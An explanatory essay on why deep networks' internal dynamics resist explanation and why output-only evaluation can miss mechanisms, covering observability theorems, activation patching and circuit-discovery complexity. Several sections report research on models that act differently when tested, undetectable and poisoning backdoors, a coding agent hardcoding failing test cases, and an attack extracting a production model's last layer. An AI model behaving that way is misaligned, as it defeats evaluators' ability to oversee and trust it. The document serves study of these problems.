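# Why the internal dynamics of deep networks are hard to explain, and what judging a model by its outputs can miss

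## Networks, internal states and outputs

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. Its smallest working part, the unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. A deep network has many layers. The weights stay fixed while the network runs, but the activations change with every input. All the activations at one layer or time step make up the network's internal state. The network's dynamics are the way this state changes from layer to layer and from step to step.

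Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, then mostly judge the trained network by its outputs, such as the label on an image, the next figure in a forecast or the text of an answer. Some researchers have long wanted to study its internals as well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this effort back decades in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In 1991, for example, Elman plotted the path of a small network's internal state as the network processed a sentence word by word. The field that now studies how a network's internals produce its behaviour is called mechanistic interpretability.

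### The network as a state update

Write x(t) for the internal state at step t, u(t) for the input that arrives at that step and y(t) for the output. Almost any network then fits two lines:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = G(x(t))

F is the rule, including the network's weights, that maps one internal state to the next. G maps a state to an observable output. The mechanism behind an output is the causal process inside the network that produces it. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) identify this mechanism with F. Two networks can differ in F and still produce the same outputs.

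A recurrent network applies the same F over and over as time passes. The neuroscience paper *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* contains a small one that produces the velocity of a reaching hand. It has 200 units, so x(t) is a list of 200 activations. Three inputs arrive: a hold signal, which ends at the cue to move, and two numbers that give the direction of the target. With the paper's settings, where a step lasts 10 milliseconds, the rule comes to

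x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.2 (J r(t) + B u(t))

Here r(t) is the list of activations after a function has set the negative ones to zero and squeezed the rest below 1. J is a 200 × 200 matrix of weights between units, and B is a 200 × 3 matrix of weights from the inputs. At each step, a unit's new value is four fifths of its old value plus one fifth of the weighted signal from the other units and the inputs. G produces two velocities, so the output has two numbers per step, while the state that generates it has 200.

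A network written this way can be studied with the mathematics of dynamical systems. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes a method that began with Sussillo and Barak. The method searches for fixed points, the states that F leaves unchanged, by minimizing ½‖F(x, u) − x‖², and then checks whether a small push away from such a state dies out or grows. In a network whose task is to remember a bit, stable fixed points can hold the remembered values. The same tools extend to feed-forward networks, in which activations pass only from earlier layers to later ones, though the tutorial review *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) describes recurrent networks as the most natural case because they repeat their rule explicitly.

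### Transformers

Most language models use a design called the transformer, whose state changes on two timescales. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, separates the two, using GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as the reference case. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. It turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, adds a vector for the token's position, and sends the result through 12 layers. The state changes from layer to layer on the faster of the two timescales.

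Each layer does two jobs. Attention lets every position collect information from itself and the positions before it: the layer works out from the activations how much weight each of those positions should get, and takes a weighted average of what they hold. A small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then treats every position separately, widening the 768 numbers to 3,072 and narrowing them again. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds to it. If h(ℓ) is the state after layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

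h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

This running sum is the residual stream. It corresponds to x, with depth in place of time, except that every layer has its own weights and therefore its own F. After the last layer of GPT-2 small, the vector at each position is a sum of 25 terms: the starting vector, 12 contributions from attention and 12 from MLPs. Researchers rely heavily on this decomposition, but each contribution depends nonlinearly on the earlier ones, so the sum shows what each one added but not how it was computed.

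The model runs through its layers once for each token it generates. It then converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The pass through the layers is deterministic, so any randomness comes from the sampling. If the model is working as an agent and calls a tool, generation pauses until the tool's result is added to the text as further input.

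In practice, programs carry information from one token to the next by storing two vectors for every token at every layer, a key and a value. Later positions use the key to decide how much weight to give the token, and the value is what they collect from it. Pakniyat proves that this cache of keys and values is an exact internal state. Each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so a new token doesn't change the earlier activations. The formula for one step in *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) has the same form as F and G. It takes the old cache and the current token and gives the new cache and a final-layer vector, which is used to compute the probabilities. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, conclude that a text-generating transformer is a recurrent network whose state grows with every token. In GPT-2 small, the state grows by 18,432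 numbers per token and reaches nearly 19 million at the model's limit of 1,024 tokens.

### Readable numbers without labels

Anyone who holds the weights can print every number in this process. Barez and colleagues contrast this with a biological brain, whose states nobody can read or alter so freely. But the numbers have no labels. In an ordinary program, a programmer names each variable and decides what it is for, whereas in a network the role of each number is left to training. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A typical training procedure starts from random weights, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Training can produce any arithmetic that lowers the error, so the 412th activation, for example, need not stand for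 anything with a name. According to the superposition hypothesis, a feature, meaning a property that the network represents internally, may also have to share its units with other features.

### Three standards for an explanation

A person who asks for an explanation of a network may want it to predict the outputs, especially on untried inputs, to identify the parts of the computation that cause the output, or to be understandable to people. Barez and colleagues split the causal standard into necessity, where disabling the parts destroys the behaviour, and sufficiency, where the parts maintain the behaviour with everything else disabled. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) include understandability in their definition of an interpretability method in *Toward Transparent AI*, as any process that characterises a system's computations in human-understandable terms.

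An explanation can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. A copy of the weights lets us compute the output for any input and contains every cause, but nobody can follow billions of multiplications. A long record of past behaviour may support good forecasts without identifying any causes. A simple account may be easy to follow but false, and Barez and colleagues complain that their field pays more attention to whether explanations make sense to people than to whether they match the mechanism, which favours persuasive explanations. One measure they propose is how much an explanation improves people's accuracy when they predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. This tests whether people can follow the explanation well enough to predict from it, but not whether it identifies the right causes, since people can predict well from a wrong account.

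### Outputs alone, and access to the inside

Output-only evaluation judges a model from its inputs and outputs. This is usually called black-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse its outputs. Internal access means being able to read, and usually also to change, the model's weights and activations. White-box access, as the same paper uses the term, includes reading and changing both, as well as permission to train the model further.

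Grey-box access covers a range of levels between white-box and black-box access, and writers define it differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical grey-box investigator as a company that deploys another firm's model and holds the logs, the prompts and the record of every tool call, but not the weights. For questions about mechanism, such a company is still in the position of an outsider, because it has many outputs but no activations.

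Reasoning that a model writes down is harder to classify as an internal state or an output. Many language models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that it is an imperfect and possibly fragile source, and the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute adds that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

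A chain of thought is part of a model's output. The model generates it token by token, with the same sampling as the answer, and a reader can read it without the weights. It is also part of the computation, because each token becomes input for the next step. But it is not a transcript of the internal state. The text and weights together determine the cache completely, so someone with both can recompute every activation. The text alone is not enough, because two different models given the same text will generally have different internal states.

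Evaluating a model only by its outputs is fast and takes few resources, and Barez and colleagues regard it as essential even where researchers can also look inside the model. Its weakness is that results on tested inputs may not hold for untested ones. Räuker and colleagues observe that a good score on a test set does not imply that the network has learned an adequate solution, because test sets rarely capture everything the network will encounter in use.

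### Replacing one activation

Reading activations shows which ones correlate with an output. To find out which ones produce it, researchers change an activation and see what happens to the output. For example, a toy network might have two inputs, a and b, and three hidden units, each of which replaces a negative sum with zero. Unit 1 computes a − b, unit 2 computes a + b, and unit 3 passes on a. The output is three times unit 1, plus unit 2, plus zero times unit 3.

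We can run the network on the input (1, 3) and then on (4, 1). We then run it on (1, 3) again, but overwrite one unit's activation with its value from the (4, 1) run and let the rest of the computation proceed.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 3) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Input (4, 1) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Input (1, 3), unit 1 replaced | 3 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Input (1, 3), unit 2 replaced | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
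| Input (1, 3), unit 3 replaced | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three activations are higher on the input with the higher output, but the replacements show that unit 1 accounts for 9 points of the 10-point difference between the outputs, unit 2 for 1, and unit 3 for none. Unit 3 plainly holds the value of a, so a researcher who only read activations could easily mistake it for part of the mechanism.

This operation is commonly called activation patching. The replacement value can come from another input, as in the table, or it can be zero or an average. Setting it to zero removes the unit's contribution. Räuker and colleagues reason that if a unit in an image classifier is the one that detects dogs, the classifier should get worse at recognizing dogs without it. He and colleagues take the replacement value from a second, "donor" input, which they call an interchange intervention, and count it a success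 when the output changes to the one the donor determines.

The shares 9, 1 and 0 add up to the full difference only because the toy network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden units. In larger networks, with more nonlinear layers between the units and the output, the effect of changing one unit can depend on which others have changed. The run with unit 1 replaced also puts the toy network in a state it never reaches by itself, because no input gives the three units the values 3, 4 and 1 together.

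### Two claims and the evidence for them

People often claim that the internal dynamics of deep networks are hard to explain even when every number in the network can be read. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an explanation. If it means predicting what the network does on a single known input, the claim is false, because anyone with the weights can run the network. The claim is stronger if explanation means predicting behaviour on inputs nobody has run or identifying causes, and strongest if it means giving an account that a person can follow.

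The companion claim is that a model's outputs, however many an evaluator collects, may not be enough to determine how the model produces them. One clear case is enough to show that this is possible. How often it happens in the networks that people train and use is a separate and more practical question.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two claims. Theorems establish what is possible under stated assumptions, which real networks may not meet. Researchers test methods of explanation on systems whose workings are already known, and in experiments where one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Training a network many times on the same task shows how much its mechanisms can vary while its performance barely changes. Researchers have also inspected single neurons and learned features, and traced causes inside language models by intervention, with mixed success.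 Observations of models before and after release link this evidence to systems in use.

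## Theorems on what outputs can and cannot reveal

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published a proof that no finite experiment can identify a sealed machine if the experimenter knows nothing about it beforehand. The experimenter can only feed the machine inputs and record its outputs. In the notation used above, each machine has a finite number of internal states x, a fixed rule F that takes it from one state to the next, and a rule G that gives the output for each state. For any such experiment, other machines would have produced the same record, even though some further experiment would tell them apart from the original.

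In *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, Fields (2012) traces the proof to an ambiguity in lists of observed transitions. Such a list could be the complete rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one. Suppose a machine has one button and one light, and the light stays off for 1,000 presses. A machine with a single state and a dead light fits this record. So does a counter with 1,001 states that turns the light on at every 1,001st press. One more press would rule out one of these machines, but if the light stays off, a slightly longer counter would still fit. Finite observation can therefore establish a minimum number of states, as Fields puts it, but never a maximum.

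The proof depends on the experimenter not knowing how many states the machine might have. Moore also showed that a finite experiment can identify a machine, except for the names of its states, if the experimenter knows how many states it has and every state can be reached from every other. In the example, someone who knows that the machine has at most 1,000 states can stop after 1,000 presses if the light has stayed off. By then the machine has either been in all its states or returned to an earlier one, so the light will never come on.

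A neural network running on a computer is also a finite machine, because the computer stores each number with limited precision. Its size is often public too, but these facts help a tester very little. The 200-unit network for reaching movements, stored at 32 bits per activation, has up to 2^6,400 possible states. Even a tiny machine can take a huge number of tests. A machine with two buttons and a light that comes on only after a particular sequence of 40 presses needs just 41 states. But there are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences, and a tester learns almost nothing from a wrong one. Someone who could read the machine's rule would find the right sequence in 40 lookups.

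### The lookup table

Moore's experimenter can always run more experiments. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, asks what would remain unknown if every experiment had been run. He imagines programmers who list every conversation a person could type within an hour in which one party replies sensibly, and who store the list in a machine. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. It then repeats the search using those two sentences and the interrogator's reply, and continues this way until the hour ends.

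The machine has a sensible answer to anything, but the programmers composed every answer in advance. In Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", so whether behaviour is intelligent must depend partly on the process that produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man plays brilliant chess, but we can learn nothing about his own ability from his moves.

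Block answers the objection that nobody could build the machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because his argument is about the concept of intelligence. He roughly estimates that the list would hold 10^1,500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe, assuming 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour.

That is a fair reply for his purpose, but it limits what the argument can tell us about networks that exist. GPT-2 small can receive about 10^4,814 different texts of its maximum length and has roughly 124 million weights, so it cannot hold a separate entry for each text. Anyone who knows the model's size can therefore rule out a complete lookup table without examining its activations. Block anticipates something like this. He says that if we define intelligence as sensible behaviour produced without an exponentially growing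 search, we have already put a condition on the internal process. Size is also a fact about the inside of the model that we can't learn from its answers alone, and knowing it rules out only the complete table. A model of modest size could still have memorized the answers to many common questions and computed the rest, and a test made of common questions would not show which it was doing.

### A variable that never reaches the output

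Control engineers ask the narrower question of whether we can work out the internal state from the outputs if we already know F and G. If we can, the system is called observable. Rudolf Kalman introduced an exact test of observability for linear systems around 1960.

Take a system with two internal variables, one of which we can see:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 1.1 x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t)

The matrix A of the update has 0.5 and 1.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the output is y = Cx with C = (1, 0). The first output is then Cx(0) and the next is CAx(0). Stacking C and CA gives the observability matrix, whose rows are

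(1, 0)

(0.5, 0)

The rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows. Here the lower row is half the upper one, so the rank is 1. We can recover the starting state only if the rank equals the number of internal variables, which is 2. Waiting longer doesn't help, because every later output adds another row of the form (0.5ᵏ, 0), where the zero means that x₂ contributes nothing to that output.

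If both variables start at 1, they develop as follows:

| Step | Output (x₁) | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 0.00000003 | 10.8 |
| 50 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ | 117 |

Judging by its output, the system seems to be coming to rest, but x₂ has grown about 117-fold. The output would have been exactly the same if x₂ had started at 0 or −5.

A variable that has no effect on the output is harmless only while it stays disconnected from the output, and in a nonlinear system that can change. Suppose the output is instead x₁ + max(0, x₂ − 100), with the same kind of threshold that many networks apply at every unit. For 48 steps the output is the same as it would be without the added term, while x₂ climbs to 97. At step 49, x₂ passes 100 and the output jumps from practically zero to 6.7. No analysis of the first 48 outputs could have predicted this jump, but anyone who could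 read x₂ and its growth rate could have predicted it from the start.

### Two networks with the same responses

Outputs can fail to identify a network's mechanism even when every unit contributes to the computation. To show this, He and colleagues built two networks of noisy on-off units. In the recurrent network, each of four units reads the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule correctly with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other network is a feed-forward chain in which each unit after the first copies its predecessor, correctly with probability 0.697. An experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain.

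We can check by hand that the two respond identically. The output of the recurrent network depends on whether an odd number of units 2, 3 and 4 were on one step earlier. Each of these had read unit 1 and two of the others. Altogether they count unit 1 three times and every other unit twice. Even counts cancel, so without mistakes the output would equal the input. To include the mistakes, turn each probability p into 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for a coin toss. These values multiply along the way from input to output:

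Recurrent network: 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155

Chain: 0.394 × 0.394 ≈ 0.155

Both networks therefore return the input correctly about 57.8% of the time, and no number of such trials gives any evidence about which network is in the box. (He and colleagues express this as an information distance of zero, the same quantity that determines how hard it is to certify a claim about a mechanism.) If a single interior unit is also recorded, even with a sensor that is wrong a tenth of the time, the evidence for the recurrent network reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average. With all four units recorded, about four trials are enough.

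He and colleagues prove that, for any delay the experimenter chooses, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with the same input-output behaviour at that delay, so this pair is not unusual. But the match holds only at the chosen delay, and they point out that another recording or intervention breaks each of the equivalences they constructed. An outsider who hadn't fixed the delay in advance would have more evidence for telling the two networks apart.

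### Good behaviour under test

People often want to know whether a language model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended goals and rules in every situation, or follows them only when someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that no finite behavioural test can settle this in general. The paper's theorem assumes that the test covers a finite set of exchanges, that models can respond to cues correlated with being tested, and that some models behave identically in all the tested exchanges but differently elsewhere.

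If two models respond with the same probabilities in every exchange that a test can produce, then every possible test record is equally likely to come from either of them, so no way of scoring the record can tell them apart better than chance. More data from the same test doesn't help, because both models would keep responding with the same probabilities.

The third assumption nearly implies the conclusion. The theorem mainly states more precisely what a test score can support, and Santos-Grueiro calls it conditional, not universal. Its practical importance depends on whether there are models that behave differently when tested. Santos-Grueiro made one by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signals a test and to diverge in equivalent contexts without the signal. Some models in use also act differently when they detect a test, but how often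 they do so can only be learned by observing them.

The same paper also gives a toy example in which an agent has to cross a 10 × 10 grid without stepping in lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the safe bridge, but after deployment they appear only half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. A fragile agent relies on the guardrails and makes mistakes without them. A third agent takes a risky shortcut to save steps whenever guardrails are scarce. All three cross safely in the test, so the results can't be used to distinguish the fragile agent's ordinary weakness from the third agent's policy of taking shortcuts when the cue is missing, or to tell either agent from the robust one.

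Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between testing and deployment. A model can react to the difference only through what it observes. If testing and deployment are equally likely, and the model's observations carry I nats (natural units) of information about whether it is being tested, the probability of any given kind of action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). With I = 0.005, the maximum difference is 10 percentage points. If the observations fully reveal whether the model is being tested, I is about 0.69 and the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit.

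More realistic tests lower the limit, which gives testers a target, though a demanding one. To guarantee a difference of at most one in a thousand, testers would have to keep the information in the observations to 0.0000005 nats or less. The observations include the tasks themselves, so a test whose questions differ from those users ask gives away information even if each question looks natural.

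### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a model and that only a secret kind of input triggers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious trainer can give any machine learning model a backdoor that nobody can detect from the model's outputs. Even for someone who can query both the clean model and the altered one, it is computationally infeasible to find a single input on which they differ.

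The guarantee assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge it. Much of internet security depends on the same unproven assumption. The guarantee also covers only testers with realistic computing power, because a tester with unlimited time could try every input.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, for some training methods, an attacker can plant a backdoor that remains undetectable even to someone with the architecture, all the weights and the training data. These methods are based on random features, meaning that the early weights are drawn at random and stay fixed while training sets the final ones. The attack works even if the attacker must use a prescribed algorithm on prescribed data, as long as they control the random numbers. This guarantee is much stronger than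 the result about outputs, which covers any model, including a transformer, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. It doesn't show that someone could do the same to a transformer trained in the usual way.

### Recovering the hidden state

There are also theorems on the other side, and the best known of them is surprisingly strong. In *Detecting Strange Attractors in Turbulence* (1981), Floris Takens considered a system whose state moves on a smooth, bounded surface with d dimensions. The rule F is smooth and reversible, and there is no noise and no outside input. An observer records one number per step. Takens proved that for almost every choice of F and of the quantity measured, a list of 2d + 1 successive outputs,

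(y(t), y(t+1), …, y(t+2d)),

corresponds to exactly one internal state. For a state that moves on a two-dimensional surface, five successive outputs are enough. As time passes, these lists trace out a copy of the hidden motion, complete with its fixed points and their stability. So the observer can recover all of the state from a single output series, without opening the system.

The example with x₂ is an exception that the words "almost every" allow for, and it takes very little to repair it. Let the output be x₁ + 0.01 x₂ instead of x₁. The rows of the observability matrix become (1, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.011), which are independent, so the rank is 2. Two outputs now give the hidden variable:

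x₂(0) = (y(1) − 0.5 y(0)) / 0.006

At least in systems like this, then, exact invisibility is a coincidence that a small change to the system would undo. But dividing by 0.006 magnifies measurement errors. If each reading can be off by 0.001, the estimate of x₂ can be off by 0.25. With a weaker connection or more noise, the estimate would be too inaccurate to use, even though x₂ could in theory still be recovered.

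Two other limits matter more for the question of mechanism. First, Takens's method recovers the state only up to a change of coordinates. The copy is a stretched and bent version of the original, and we can't tell from it which unit holds what. Two networks can distribute their computation across units quite differently and still yield the same copy. Second, the method describes only the states that the system visited during the recording, so it would not have revealed the threshold at 100.

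A recurrent network that runs without input and settles into a low-dimensional pattern comes reasonably close to meeting the theorem's assumptions, although many networks discard information, so F has no inverse. A text-generating transformer fits them poorly because its sampler adds randomness, its outputs are discrete tokens, and its state grows with each token. Mathematicians have extended the theorem to some driven and noisy systems, but it hardly guarantees that a chatbot's activations can be reconstructed from its conversations.

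Carlini and colleagues (2024) give a more direct result for language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They recovered the last layer of commercial models from their outputs, using the fact that this layer is linear. In a model of GPT-2 small's dimensions, the layer multiplies the final vector h, which has 768 numbers, by a matrix W to give one score per token. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose we collect the scores for 1,000 different prompts in a table, with one column per prompt. Each column is W times a vector of 768 numbers, so the table's rank can't be higher than 768. Computing the rank therefore gives the width of the hidden state, and a standard decomposition of the table recovers W.

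The attack reveals the last layer W only up to another change of coordinates, because for any invertible matrix M, the layer WM applied to M⁻¹h gives the same scores as W applied to h. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and confirmed that their hidden states were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. They also recovered the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its full last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

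Outputs can therefore reveal part of a deployed model's internals almost exactly. But the attack needed more than ordinary text. It relied on programming interfaces that, at the time, let customers see some token probabilities and shift the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The attack also recovered only the one layer with no nonlinear step between it and the scores, not the attention and MLP layers, which do most of the computing.

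### The case for better behavioural tests

Because very different processes can end in the same result, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators stop studying behaviour too early, after looking only at scores. Biologists and psychologists have learned a great deal about animals and people by watching what they do and then changing their surroundings. Researchers could study AI agents the same way.

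Their definition can be stated in terms of identification. Let M(π) be the score of an agent with policy π, and let φ(π) be a property we care about, such as the agent's strategy. If two agents have the same M but different φ, the score doesn't identify the property. A good behavioural test is a further measurement B, taken from the agent's actions, that differs whenever φ differs.

Suppose two coding agents each produce a fix that passes all the unit tests, but one hardcoded the failing cases and the other repaired the underlying fault. Their scores are equal, but the size and structure of their edits would probably reveal the difference. Cherep and colleagues also describe a robotics comparison in which a simple oscillator that ignored its sensors was competitive with learned walking controllers on the usual benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers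 got much worse and the oscillator kept going. Changing the environment exposed whether a controller used its sensors, a difference in mechanism that the benchmarks had missed.

Some of the same researchers also built a system that intercepts web pages and alters one thing at a time, such as a product's price or rating, before a shopping agent sees them. This lets them attribute a choice to a particular cause without using the agent's weights or activations. They found that leading agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all the signals they varied.

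Lazy testing probably explains many cases in which outputs seem to leave the mechanism open, and the proposal is a good remedy for it. But the proposal only partly answers the theorems, because its definition specifies what B should achieve without guaranteeing that a suitable B exists. If φ is a purely internal property, like the difference between the twin networks at their matched delay, the available experiment may produce no evidence of it. If φ concerns behaviour under rare conditions, a suitable test exists, but someone has to find those conditions, as with the 40-press code. Cherep and colleagues regard work on internals as a complement to behavioural tests, because the tests can reveal a pattern and researchers with internal access can then find out how the model produces it. They add that findings about internals are hard to translate into descriptions of behaviour that hold across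 environments.

### Worst cases and ordinary training

Moore's larger machines, Block's table and the undetectable backdoors are worst cases. They prove that a misleading machine exists, or that a skilled attacker could build one. They don't show how often training produces anything similar, and there are reasons to think it rarely produces the most extreme examples.

One reason is that training is a kind of learning from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) uses this to show that a common type of attacker can't have the advantage that a cryptographer has. This attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning, which here means that the secret trigger condition enters training only through the labels of the training examples. If the attack works, the training run has learned the condition from labelled examples, since the resulting model reacts to triggers and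 not to other inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a copy with the same guaranteed accuracy, so a condition too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger conditions of the same form, each with a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When the key was drawn at random so that recovering it was a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance, meaning the attacker couldn't get that condition into the model in the first place.

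This rules out a good deal, but it doesn't solve the tester's main problem. Kaneko's defender starts with a representative set of labelled triggers, and a tester who has seen only normal behaviour has none. The result is about reconstructing a trigger condition, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or control the randomness of training, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

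Most networks have no attacker, and their training typically responds only to errors in the outputs. In the linear example, a weight that affects only x₂ has no effect on any output, so training would get no signal about it. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to build an elaborate process that has no effect on the outputs throughout training. But it can easily leave behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to chance, because the weights it sets for the training examples also determine the outputs for all other inputs. The version with a threshold at 100 models this better than the version in which x₂ stays hidden forever.

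The twin networks point to a problem that can arise without anyone hiding anything. If two mechanisms give the same outputs on the training data, they have the same training error, so that error can't determine which one a network learns. That depends on other things, such as the network's architecture, its random starting weights and the order of the examples. We couldn't tell from even a perfect test score which mechanism the network had learned.

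## Theorems on why internal access is not enough

Someone who can read the weights can tell the twin networks apart immediately, because one has loops and the other doesn't. But they can know every weight and still have no usable account of what the weights do together. Several theorems show why, and a few also quantify how hard it is to find such an account.

### Many weight settings, one function

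If a network has one hidden layer of 10 units, swapping units 3 and 7 along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change its output on any input, because the output is a sum over the units and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Ten units have 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders, so unless two units are identical, that many different weight settings compute the same function. For the 3,072 units in one MLP of GPT-2 small, the number of orders has more than 9,000 digits.

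If a unit turns negative sums into zero, we can also double its incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. Any other positive factor works too, so infinitely many settings are equivalent.

This is a minor problem, because all the reordered networks have the same mechanism under different labels, so an explanation of one carries over to the rest. But a unit's position and the raw size of its weights mean nothing by themselves, and we can't compare two networks by subtracting one list of weights from the other.

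### Parts that do not contribute separately

A more serious difficulty is that the parts of a nonlinear system need not have separate effects. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. Raising a from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if b is 0 and lowers it by 1 if b is 1. Averaged over these two cases, a has no effect, and the same is true of b, even though a and b together determine the output.

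No method can split XOR's output into a contribution from a alone plus a contribution from b alone. If one could, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would have the same total as those for (1, 0) and (0, 1), because each pair contains both values of a and both values of b once. But the first total is 0 and the second is 2.

The same thing happens among hidden units. This small network computes XOR with four of them:

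unit 1 = a + b

unit 2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

unit 3 = max(0, a − b)

unit 4 = max(0, b − a)

score = ½ unit 1 − unit 2 + ½ unit 3 + ½ unit 4

The network answers 1 if the score is above ¼. To find out which units matter, we can set some of them to zero.

| Units removed | Score for (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | all correct |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | all correct |
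| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | wrong on (1, 1) |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | all correct |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | all correct |

Removing unit 2 breaks the network, and removing unit 1 as well repairs it. So how important unit 2 is depends on which other units are present.

Testing n parts of a network one at a time takes n experiments, but testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers divides its attention into 12 parallel parts called heads. He et al. tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads for one task. Testing every combination of all 144 heads would take about 2 × 10⁴³ experiments, which is infeasible. This matters only if the parts interact strongly, and we can't tell from the number of combinations whether they do in a particular trained model.

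### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Researchers often look for a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out one task, and want it to be as small as possible. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard that search is for multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component. They required each circuit to be sufficient in the sense described earlier, so it must reproduce the network's output on its own.

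Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a sufficient circuit of at most a given size, such as 50 neurons, for one particular input. We can check a proposed circuit by running it once. But every known method for finding one, or ruling one out, has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem moves to a class that they believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit then requires ruling out a mismatch on all inputs.

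Finding the smallest circuit remains hard when the search is restricted to shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a circuit that is at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one.

A much weaker goal is easy to reach. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron that we know it needs. To find one, we can list the neurons and remove them in order. The output is right with none removed and presumably wrong with all removed, so one removal along the way makes it wrong. We can find that neuron among 1,000 in about ten runs by repeatedly halving the part of the list that contains it. But the rest of the circuit may consist mostly of neurons that do nothing.

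Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of practical methods. An automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 goes through the components one at a time and removes those that barely affect the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. The order of removal can also change which circuit such a method finds. In the four-unit network, if we try removing units 1 and 2 first, we end up with units 3 and 4, and vice versa.

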